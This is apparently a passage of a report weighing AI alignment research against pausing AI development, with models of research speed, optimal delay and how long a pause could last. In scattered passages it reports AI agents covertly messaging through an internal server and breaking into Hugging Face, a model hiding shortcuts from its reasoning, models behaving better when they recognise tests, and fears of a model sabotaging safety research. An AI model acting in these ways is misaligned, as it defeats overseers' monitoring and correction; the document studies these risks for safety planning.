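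Some people think the extra time would be worth even less than that. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an argument that alignment is like aviation safety, where engineers study crashed aircraft and fix one fault at a time. On this view, researchers would find nothing deep during a period set aside for "researching alignment", because they would have no contact with the systems that matter. This argument is stronger against stopping early than against stopping late, when researchers would have powerful models to study.

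In the model from economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause that moves chips from capability research to safety research produces safety knowledge more than four times as fast as one that gives all the chips to customers. If safety research produced no knowledge, pausing would only add risk, because existing AI models would be in use for longer.

### Work that more people cannot hurry

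The square root is a guess, and difficulty can still matter if the guess is wrong. Some research can be divided among many people, but other research is *serial*, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. Nate Soares, who thinks alignment needs a lot of serial work, gives a toy example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if it gets all of the divisible work done.

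Soares adds a more realistic version of the divisible part, in which only a tenth of the people do the job correctly, and only half the time. This version takes 1,800 people ten years. The roughly 600 researchers of 2025 would need 30 years, so hiring would still help. With 720 researchers, the divisible part would take 25 years, the same as the serial part, and hiring more would make no difference. The exponent on researchers would then be zero, and every further dollar should go to gaining time.

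Soares expects theoretical alignment work to be mostly serial, since it may have to wait for a generation of researchers who grew up with half-finished versions of the right ideas. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once. One commenter on the post pointed out that the examples of serial work were all mathematical or theoretical, and that engineering can speed up enormously when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment has not reached the engineering stage, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

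That disagreement is partly about difficulty. If alignment is manageable, that will probably be because ordinary engineering is enough, in which case the number of researchers matters a lot. If it is very hard, that may be because it needs new theory, which gives a pessimist some reason to use a lower exponent for researchers. If b is that exponent, the best share for restraint is c/(c + b).

| How strongly time responds to restraint spending | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
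|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| c = 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 83% |

In the first row, lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.1 raises restraint's share from 17% to 50%. Someone who thinks the two exponents are equally likely, and that each doubling of progress is worth the same in either case, should use their average, 0.3, which gives restraint a 25% share.

There is little evidence about the true exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a variant in which the growth of knowledge depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. If researchers are counted individually, doubling their number from 600 to 1,200 would then speed up growth by only 11%. For that doubling, the effect is about the same as with an exponent of 0.15. With that exponent and c at 0.1, about 40% of the budget would go to restraint.

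Pessimists about headcount say that adding alignment researchers doesn't bring a solution sooner, because a talented newcomer tends to start a new line of research and rarely speeds up anyone else's. If every line would succeed after exactly 30 years, a hundred of them would take as long as one. But research times vary. If each line had the same chance of a breakthrough every year, and took 30 years on average, the first success among n independent lines would come after 30/n years on average. Researchers working entirely separately would then be as useful as a perfectly coordinated team.

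Pursuing more lines of research in parallel can probably make up for some lost time, but not all of it. Suppose each line needs at least ten years of groundwork, and after that a breakthrough takes another 20 years on average. With four lines, the first success comes after 15 years on average, and with a hundred it still takes a little over ten. If a dangerous system is 12 years away, four lines have a 33% chance of producing a success in time. Doubling the number of lines raises that to 55%, and so does delaying the system by two years. When the deadline is close to the minimum time that research needs, a short delay can help as much as doubling the number of lines.

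Like Krakovna's portfolio argument, this calculation favours lines of research that fail for different reasons. OpenAI made a similar argument when it announced a grant of about £5.6 million to a fund called The Alignment Project. It said nobody yet knows which approaches will last as AI improves, and that outside researchers should do foundational work that does not depend on the success of today's dominant methods.

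People also disagree about whose work counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a 2026 post by two people who work in AI safety, says that little of the field's work is unarguably a direct attempt to work out how to align superintelligent systems, though much of the rest aims at the same end less directly. One reply agreed that more people should work on foundations, but thought it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that everyone else's incremental progress doesn't help. This disagreement affects the best split only if the next people hired would be more useful, or less useful, than current researchers. If a fixed fraction of researchers do useful work, progress is lower under every split, but the best split doesn't change.

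### When restraint does more than buy time

Restraint might also protect people if alignment research never succeeds. For example, governments could permanently prevent anyone from building superintelligent systems. That protection matters only if research fails, so its value depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose extra spending on restraint creates a 4% chance of a permanent ban that holds. The spending adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival if alignment had a 90% chance of succeeding anyway, and 3.6 points if alignment had only a 10% chance.

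Delay also has downsides, which give difficulty another way to matter. In the example from Section 1, research reaches 50 units in five years. If alignment needs only 40, a sixth year adds nothing to safety, but it postpones whatever good AI would do and exposes people to another year of background risk, meaning death or disaster from other causes (Section 4 puts numbers on this). If alignment needs 55 units, the same year makes the difference between success and failure. Someone who takes these downsides into account wants only as much progress as alignment needs, which depends on D.

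Someone can ignore the difficulty of alignment when splitting effort only if they believe that slowing AI does nothing but add research time, that the delay has no downside beyond the money spent to get it, and that extra researchers are equally valuable on easy and hard problems. I doubt many people believe all three.

### Are time and researchers complements?

People who support doing both often say that the two strategies strengthen each other, because researchers need time to make progress and extra time is useful only if researchers are there to use it. If so, the two are what economists call *complements*, meaning that more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable.

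For progress itself, this is true. Since A = T√N, an extra year adds more progress when the field is bigger. Under this formula, in a field of 600 with ten years to go, losing one average researcher would reduce progress about as much as losing three days. That researcher would therefore do better to work on restraint if doing so for a whole career could delay the dangerous system by more than three days. In a field of 6,000, a delay of more than about seven hours would be enough.

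But progress is valuable only because it might be enough to solve alignment. Under the log-uniform belief, every doubling of progress adds the same amount to the chance of success. Since log A is log T plus half of log N, time and researchers add to that chance separately. If difficulty is between 1 and 1,000 units, doubling the time adds 10 percentage points and doubling the researchers adds 5, regardless of how much there is of the other, as long as progress stays within that range. A larger field gets more done in an extra year, but it has also already made more progress, so each further unit is less likely to be the one that solves the problem. These two effects cancel exactly, so a donor with this belief who hears that someone else has doubled alignment funding has no reason to value slowing AI more or less than before.

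The cancellation fails when people have a firmer idea of where the threshold is. Suppose T is 10 and N is 100, so A is 100, and everyone knows that D is 250. Doubling the time raises A to 200 and doubling the researchers raises it to 141, so neither is enough alone, but doubling both raises it to 283, which is enough. In this case the two are strong complements. If D were 130, doubling either would be enough and doubling the other as well would add nothing, so they would be substitutes.

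Cotton-Barratt expects most people's beliefs about a problem of unknown difficulty to form one broad hump on a logarithmic scale, rather than a flat line or a single point. Until progress reaches the peak, each further doubling is more likely to succeed than the last, and time and researchers are complements. After the peak, they become substitutes. His Section 2 example of a task with a large routine part fits this, because anyone who hasn't finished the routine part would need a lot of both. So the case for pairing the two strategies is strongest for people who think present efforts fall well short of the most likely difficulty.

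Gan's model shows the same change from complements to substitutes. In its main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A month of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of later risk, and moving the capability researchers' chips to safety during a pause makes learning roughly 2.2 times as fast. Suppose the company pauses at the start and later resumes its old path. Leaving out the small risk during the pause, the first three months add about 9 percentage points to the chance of survival at the usual rate and about 20 at the faster one. A second year of pausing would add about 23 points at the usual rate but only 12 at the faster one, because the first year of faster research would already have removed most of the danger.

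## How does the best split move as alignment looks harder?

According to Section 3, the best split can be independent of difficulty only if delay has no downside beyond the money spent on it. But each year of delay prolongs exposure to background risks such as disease, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the best split does depend on difficulty. Whether greater difficulty favors slowing AI or solving alignment depends on what people mean by "hard".

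### Three meanings of "hard"

Some people who call alignment hard mean that the risk is high today, so anyone who launched a superintelligence this year would probably lose control of it. Others mean that the risk falls slowly, so another year of research would make little difference. A third group thinks the problem is beyond present human ability, however long we work on it. The level of risk today doesn't determine how fast research can lower it. For example, a disease that kills nine in ten patients might be a year from a cure.

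Let P be the risk of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence on a given date, and suppose research lowers P at a proportional rate of k a year. If k is 10%, a risk of 30% falls by 2.9 percentage points in the first year. Now suppose the launch is five years away. Delaying it by a year reduces the risk by as much as making research 20% faster for those five years, because both produce six years' worth of research. This holds for any k and P. The only difference is that the delay exposes everyone to another year of background risk, b. This lowers the chance of survival by b × (1 − P), because another disaster makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well.

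Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, the risk at launch is 30%, and k is 10%. The extra year and the faster research each remove 2.9 points of risk, and background risk during that year adds only 0.07 points. If the risk at launch were 60%, each would remove 5.7 points. High risk today is therefore a reason to spend more on both strategies, but it hardly changes the ratio between them.

Slower progress does shift the best split away from short delays and towards research, especially research that might raise k. If k is 1%, the extra year and the faster research each remove only 0.3 points, and background risk cancels about a quarter of the delay's benefit. If k is 0.1%, faster research still helps very slightly, but the delay does more harm than good.

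If the problem is beyond present human ability, k is zero for today's researchers, so neither more of their work nor a short delay would help. Only a delay long enough for something else to change could help, such as one that lasts until there are much more capable researchers. This belief shifts the split away from present alignment work and towards lasting restraint, if that is possible.

### Why the speed of progress matters more than the starting risk

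Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, modeled as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

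That figure says little about whether to wait, because it leaves out the option of launching later. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where P₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best plan is to launch immediately. With his death rates, the formula gives these delays:

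| Fall in risk each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 3% | None | 20 years |
| 1% | None | 14 years |
| 0.5% | None | None |

The starting risk has little effect on the best length of delay when progress is fast. If research halves the risk every year, a world that starts at 80% is only two years behind one that starts at 20%. Even a starting risk of 99% would justify a delay of only about five years. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly, but not too slowly. When progress is very slow, more people die during the wait than the extra safety would save.

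Bostrom also considers safety progress that changes speed. Once a system capable of AGI exists, researchers can test it directly and use its help, so he expects very fast progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, he expects several years at the earlier pace and then very little progress. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. Hurrying to reach that stage can also be worthwhile. In one case where AGI is five years away, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

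In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. This fits Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI, but not his advice to consider pausing afterwards. The advice to hurry also depends heavily on how much is lost with each year of waiting.

### What a year of delay costs

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. The two figures are compatible because the death rate of the people alive now will rise as they age, but the lower one is better for a delay of a few years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, though ageing would shorten that somewhat.

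Carlsmith's more basic objection is to counting only people who are alive now. He thinks ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission in a decision that could end humanity. He also doubts that the model captures what existing people want, because if it did, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. Bostrom notes at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

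For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the relevant background risk is the chance of some other existential catastrophe. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 6%. Counting future people therefore greatly reduces the estimated harm from each year of delay, because most individual deaths do not threaten civilisation.

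From these two rates, Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. More exactly, the break-even rate is b × (1 − P). With P at 30%, that is 0.07 points a year if only humanity's survival counts and 0.53 if individual deaths do. He thinks research could easily reduce the risk faster than this for years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises advocates who would keep AI paused over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is still falling.

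Background risk might not stay constant during a delay. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about waiting is that AI may lower the difficulty of building biological weapons faster than defences improve. But waiting would do less harm if weaker AI systems helped prevent pandemics or cure diseases. It would also do less harm than he calculates if safe superintelligence removed only part of the background risk, because he assumes it would remove all of it.

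### How long should we wait?

To turn this into a length of time, suppose the risk starts at 30% and falls at rate k. The chance of surviving both the delay and the launch is

e^(−bt) × (1 − P).

Each further moment of delay reduces the risk at launch in proportion to kP and adds background risk in proportion to b(1 − P). The two are equal when

P = b/(k + b).

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that the best plan for humanity's survival is to wait until the risk of launching AGI falls to a certain threshold, and to launch immediately if it is already lower. The threshold depends on how fast that risk is falling and on the background risk. If the risk falls at 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1%, the threshold is about 1%. An actor that cares mostly about its own survival would accept more risk. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of destruction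 every year would launch at 9%.

The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the launch level, but not the level itself. The table gives the best delay for four speeds of progress, and the risk that would remain if restraint could last only three years.

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Best delay, b = 0.1% | Best delay, b = 0.75% | Risk after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 1.5% |
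| 10% a year | 34 years | 14.6 years | 22% |
| 1% a year | 119 years | None | 29% |
| 0.1% a year | None | None | 30% |

(These are continuous rates, so at 100% a year the risk falls by 63% in the first year, not to zero.)

As slower progress makes alignment harder, the best delay first grows and then disappears. In the slowest case, the launch level is 50% even with the lower background risk, so a 30% risk is already low enough to launch. This happens only because the model treats background risk as permanent until superintelligence arrives. If people could reduce that risk in other ways, they would have more reason to wait.

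The long delays in the middle rows are also sensitive to background risk. If that risk rose from 0.1% to 1% a year, the 34-year delay would shrink to 12 years.

Progress probably won't continue at one proportional rate for a century, either. The threshold model from Section 2 gives a different pattern. Suppose difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 units, researchers add 10 units a year, and the default launch is in five years. Launching then would carry a 43% risk. A sixth year of research would remove 2.6 points, and each later year would remove less. With a background risk of 0.75%, the best time to launch would be after about 24 years, when the risk would be about 20%. That is a very high risk to accept, but by then another year would remove only about 0.6 points.

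### What a short pause can do

If restraint can last only three years, most of the longer delays in the table are not possible. With the lower background risk, a three-year pause raises the chance of survival by 28 percentage points when k is 100%, by 7.5 when it is 10%, and by 0.7 when it is 1%. When k is 0.1%, the pause lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 points.

The three-year pause also captures much less of the possible benefit when alignment is harder. It achieves 96% of what the best delay would when k is 100%, 29% when k is 10%, and 6% when k is 1%.

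Based on these numbers, a short pause seems to help little if alignment turns out to be very hard, though people often defend a pause as insurance against that case. If all four rates are equally likely, a three-year pause adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of survival, and more than three quarters of that gain comes from the world where research is fastest. The best argument for a short pause is that research might be about to succeed and need a little more time. If Bostrom is right that progress will be fastest once researchers have the real system, the pause should also come late.

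### How long could restraint last?

Section 1 gave Carlsmith's estimate of how quickly a secret project could catch up with a paused leader. He based it on a 2024 finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests of AI ability into a single scale and found a factor of about 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. It found a factor of 16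 to 60 for 2023–2025, depending on the method, and forecast about 20 for the following year.

The time needed to catch up is the logarithm of the leader's advantage divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | With a tenth of the computing power | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2024 input | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
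| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI | 20 | 9 months | 18 months |

So by Epoch AI's best guess, the secret projects would need less than half as long as Carlsmith calculated. But this estimate is very uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range, a project with a tenth of the computing power would take anywhere from seven months to 3.3 years.

A pause might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as models get bigger. If developers stopped building bigger models, such gains would slow or stop. But the paper extrapolates from small experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much computing power, and Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better data instead. AI systems that do research could also speed up progress.

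A rival that catches up with a paused leader may still be unable to build a catastrophic system. If the leader stopped when such a system would still need ten times as much computing power, a rival with a tenth of the leader's power would have to increase its own a hundredfold. At a tenfold increase per year, that would take two years, compared with one year to match the leader. Stopping earlier therefore allows a pause to last longer before a rival can build a dangerous system, but it leaves researchers with only weaker systems to study.

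Governments could try to restrict the research itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines a system that bans training runs above a set limit on computing power. As algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, until in the extreme case a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model. Hardware progress adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year.

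Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. Verifying those limits is harder than counting chips, because governments may refuse to let inspectors into secret programmes. Relatively few people can currently advance frontier AI, so others might notice if many of them disappeared into such a programme. This safeguard would mostly vanish if AI systems could do the research.

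Even two countries that both wanted to pause could find it hard to keep going. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. Each can safely stay in the agreement only if it would discover secret development by the other in time to respond. But because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The countries therefore have to spend more and more on monitoring, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

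In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, the pause lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Alignment work can therefore make a pause last longer, an effect the formula in Section 3 leaves out. The exact durations depend on assumed costs and benefits, but all are much shorter than the five-year pause between the US and China that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its Plan A.

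Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold out for a few years, but is much less confident about decades. Countries might leave after a change of leadership, and the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would itself be frightening.

### What each belief implies

**Alignment is easy.** Suppose the risk at launch would be about 1% and research reduces it at 10% a year. An extra year would then remove about 0.1 points of risk and add about the same amount of background risk. Counting individual deaths, it would do more harm than good. There is little reason to slow down, and extra alignment research is worth little too, though it at least has no cost in delay. (Whether the evidence supports this belief is a question for Section 5.)

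The case for restraint is strongest if we think **alignment needs a few more years**, because a pause that might be achievable would then bring most of the benefit. Restraint should get a substantial share of the effort, mainly to make a late pause possible. Alignment research needs enough people and computing power to use the pause well.

**Alignment needs decades.** A three-year pause is still worth having if risk falls at 10% a year, but it leaves a risk of 22%. Doubling the length of the pause, or the speed of research throughout it, would reduce that to about 16%. If political limits make a longer pause impossible, further spending on restraint achieves nothing and the next dollar should go to research, though that may not reduce the risk much either. By the square-root rule in Section 3, doubling the speed of research takes four times as many researchers. And if risk falls at only 1%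 a year, doubling the speed reduces the risk after three years by less than one percentage point.

This belief is therefore a reason to look for ways to change the limits, such as cheaper monitoring that would let an agreement last, or new methods that would make researchers more productive. Spending more on the same short pause would not help much.

**Present humans cannot solve alignment.** Carlsmith describes a strategy of "pause and enhance", which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky favour. They want to halt AI development while scientists find ways to make people more intelligent, and then leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer would avoid some of those delays,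 but he thinks the technology is still quite far off.

Suppose the risk is 90%, enhancement takes 20 years, and only then does the risk start to fall at 10% a year. A three-year pause would achieve nothing. A 30-year pause would raise the chance of survival from 10% to about 65%, even after counting a background risk of 0.1% a year. Under this belief, present alignment research should get almost nothing, and extra spending on restraint would help only if it made a decades-long pause more likely. Raising the chance of a 30-year pause by one percentage point would add about half a point to the chance of survival.

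## How hard is alignment, and should we find out before committing?

People who have worked on alignment for years disagree about how much more work it needs, and some doubt that any amount would be enough. The best split can depend on who is right, so one option is to measure the difficulty before dividing the budget. Whether that would work depends on how much researchers can learn from today's AI systems and whether there would still be time to act on it.

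### What informed people think

One estimate from early 2026 compares the labour that has gone into alignment with the labour behind earlier feats of engineering and mathematics. It uses a difficulty scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (an open problem in computer science) and impossible. The rough figures, worked out with help from AI models, are 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle figure of about 10,000.

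Work on steam safety reached a total of 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached that total around 1950, when a Moon landing still looked decades away. The author thinks alignment falls between the two and guesses that it is 10–20% done. Taken literally, that implies a total of 50,000–100,000 person-years, or 18,000–270,000 using the full range of estimates for effort so far. Even if only 40,000 person-years remain, the roughly 600 full-time researchers of 2025 would need almost 70 years. The author assumes that superintelligence is perhaps 5 to 20 years away, and so wants the field to grow more than twice as fast and, if possible, to have more time.

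These totals all scale with the 10–20% guess, which is a personal judgement. The author is optimistic because language models already understand human values well, so the remaining problem is getting them to care, and because safety in most industries comes from adding one precaution after another. Alignment may instead need a new theory, which the author finds unlikely but can't rule out. In that case, much of the past effort may be of little use. Also, nobody could learn from an AI system that had already taken control the way steam engineers learned from boilers that exploded.

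An alignment researcher at Anthropic agrees that current models are quite well aligned and that present levels of investment are working, but expects the problem to get substantially harder. The researcher worries that companies will use a misaligned model to design its successor. Even a model that couldn't take over the world could sabotage the safety research and align the next model with its own goals. The researcher gives each such scenario less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe.

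Critics reply that each model can help align the next, which is only slightly more capable, and that the first steps have gone well. The Anthropic researcher agrees that this is the main hope but thinks the jumps between models are growing, because the length of the tasks AI can complete has been rising exponentially. One critic answered that the jumps in the same data are constant on a logarithmic scale. But this approach depends on whether the older model can still catch the newer one's mistakes, which neither scale measures.

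In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he thinks models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Dishonesty and cheating on training objectives remain unsolved, and he expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. He considers it perhaps the best news that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor each other. If models did start scheming, he warns, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

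Barak wrote that in March, and events in July made it look less certain. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an internal software server as a message board before breaking into Hugging Face. The article also summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which the company acknowledges that current research does not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

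Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no general procedure can certify that a complex AI system will meet a given target in every situation it might face. For some kinds of system the problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can always give the right answer. But Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. Similar results hold for ordinary software, which engineers still make safe enough to fly aircraft. Großmann's results rule out certainty in general, but the threshold in Section 1 can be set at any acceptable probability of failure.

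Großmann's other arguments matter more for how to split safety effort. Rare failures add up at scale. A system that fails once in a million actions will fail a thousand times a day if it takes a billion actions a day. Well-aligned systems could also cause harm together, for example through competition, and widespread use of AI could change the values that developers are trying to align it with. On this view, alignment will never be solved in a way that lets a pause safely end. Alignment work would have to continue for as long as AI is in use, like aircraft maintenance, and even a lot of it would not address some risks.

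### What current models can tell us

Apart from Großmann, these writers mainly disagree about future systems. Good behaviour today does little to settle the disagreement, because both optimists and pessimists expect it. Suppose someone is 70% confident that alignment is tractable, and thinks today's models have a 95% chance of passing a set of safety tests if it is. Suppose they put that chance at 80% if alignment is hard because present methods fail on superhuman systems, since training on human feedback can work well while humans can judge the results. A pass should raise their confidence only to about 73%, while a failure should lower it to about 37%.

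Most real failures should move them less than that, because many optimists also expect models to cheat when developers train them hard on scored tasks. A failure is more informative if it affects people's ability to find and fix other failures, as some recent ones do.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought alignment was improving. Training can therefore remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. The result doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything. Developers can easily avoid this mistake by not penalising what models write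 in their reasoning.

Tests can miss problems for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks found new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This supports Barak's view that alignment improves through repeated experiments, although developers can repair a model after it fails in use only if the failure is survivable. It also shows that good results on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, and the step from short to long tasks is smaller than the step from human to superhuman ability.

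Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that awareness of testing can inflate safety scores, though it does not show that the models were being deliberately deceptive. The effect already complicates measuring how hard alignment is, and it could become much worse because more capable models will probably be better at telling tests from real use.

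### What would it be worth to know?

The *value of information* is how much better someone expects to do by learning something before they choose. If nothing they could learn would change their choice, the information has no value to them.

In the two-world model from Section 2, learning how hard alignment is can change the best split. With constant returns and a 70% chance that alignment is tractable, the best plan was to put everything into alignment, which added 21 percentage points to the chance of survival on average. Someone who knew the truth could always choose the right strategy and add 30, so perfect information is worth 9 points.

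Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether alignment is tractable or hard. If it finds that alignment is hard, the chance that alignment is tractable falls from 70% to 37%, and the whole budget should move to restraint. Following the study's result adds 24 points on average, 3 more than deciding without the study. If the study is right only 65% of the time, a finding of "hard" still leaves a 56% chance that alignment is tractable. The money should then stay in alignment whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing.

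The table compares this with Section 2's model of diminishing returns, where both strategies have log-uniform thresholds between 1 and 1,000 units and the budget is 1,000.

| How often the study is right | Value with constant returns | Value with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 points | 0.2 points |
| 80% | 3 points | 0.7 points |
| 100% | 9 points | 2.7 points |

With logarithmic returns, even a weak study has some value because it can shift the split slightly. But a good study is worth much less than it would be with constant returns, because diminishing returns already justify funding both strategies, and splitting the budget protects against most of the loss from being wrong about which is better.

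When returns diminish, the last units of the budget also achieve less, so the study can still be worthwhile. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth funding if it costs less than about 15% of the budget, compared with 12.5% under constant returns.

In other cases, learning how hard alignment is would not change how the budget should be split. If slowing AI only buys research time, the formula in Section 3 might give restraint 17% of the budget whether alignment needs 40 units of progress or 500. It would be more useful to study how much extra researchers speed up the work, because if the effect is small enough, restraint's share would rise to 50%.

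Where background risk makes delay dangerous, it is most useful to measure how quickly research is lowering the risk from AI. The best way to find out may be to do the research and track the results. If so, early alignment work has some value as a measurement even if it fails. Early work on restraint can likewise help show how much political effort a lasting slowdown would take, which nobody knows either.

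### Should measurement come first?

The ratio of years in Section 1 comes from a 2023 argument that finding out how hard alignment is may matter more in the short term than solving it. Its author was about 60% confident in the claims and thought opinions on the ratio varied widely. Some machine learning researchers seemed to think it was about 1, meaning that safety would take no extra time. Leading companies acted as if it was between 1.1 and 1.5, and many researchers at places like MIRI thought it was 2 or possibly far more.

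The case for measuring the difficulty of alignment first is that this might be much easier than solving alignment, even if alignment is very hard. A particular alignment method might fail only when systems approach human ability, but the causes of failure, such as deception, might show up in weaker systems. Researchers could turn the intuitions of optimists and pessimists into predictions about these weaker systems and try to produce the failures that pessimists expect. If alignment proved very hard, public evidence of this would also help persuade companies and governments to stop AI development.

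The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Existing models have behaved in several worrying ways, and Amodei gave the July attack as one of his reasons for slowing down. But the incidents haven't made estimates of alignment's difficulty converge. The best split of effort depends on how hard such failures would be to prevent in a much more capable system, and that is harder to establish than whether they can happen.

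One reader of the 2023 argument described the alternative of solving the easier parts of alignment first and using the rate of progress to judge how hard the rest is. That would work if the problem gets harder gradually, but it would be misleading if the easier parts have little to do with the hard ones, or if one missing piece blocks the rest.

The ratio is also a poor measure of difficulty, because it changes when companies speed up. Suppose it would take 12 years to build AGI safely. If the current path leads to AGI in ten years, the ratio is 1.2. If companies spend more and shorten that path to four years, the ratio becomes 3, although nobody has learned anything about alignment. The same ratio can also imply very different amounts of restraint. A ratio of 1.5 means five extra years if AGI is ten years away, but only one if it is two years away.

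The definition also assumes that humanity waits until it is more than 95% confident of safety, but in Section 4's examples the best risk to accept was about 1% in one and 9% in another. So a ratio might help in planning a slowdown on a known timetable, but someone choosing a split would learn more from estimates of the remaining work and the speed of research.

### Building the brakes

Measuring first takes up time that may be needed to arrange a pause. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away and an agreement to pause takes three years to negotiate and verify. If nobody starts until there is strong evidence that alignment is hard, only evidence from the next two years will come in time. If governments prepare the agreement in advance, evidence from any point in the five years can still lead to a pause.

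Carlsmith uses "building the brakes" to mean preparing to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. The brakes are like a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell something later without having to do so. Preparing them takes money and political effort now, but it does not delay the benefits of AI unless someone uses the brakes. That makes restraint more attractive to people who think alignment is probably manageable. Carlsmith would prefer checks at each new level of capability to a single long pause, with decision-makers weighing the pros and cons each time.

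The ability to slow AI development does little good if nobody is willing to use it. Many AI companies have written safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no independent oversight of safety decisions. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

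### OpenAI's autumn pause

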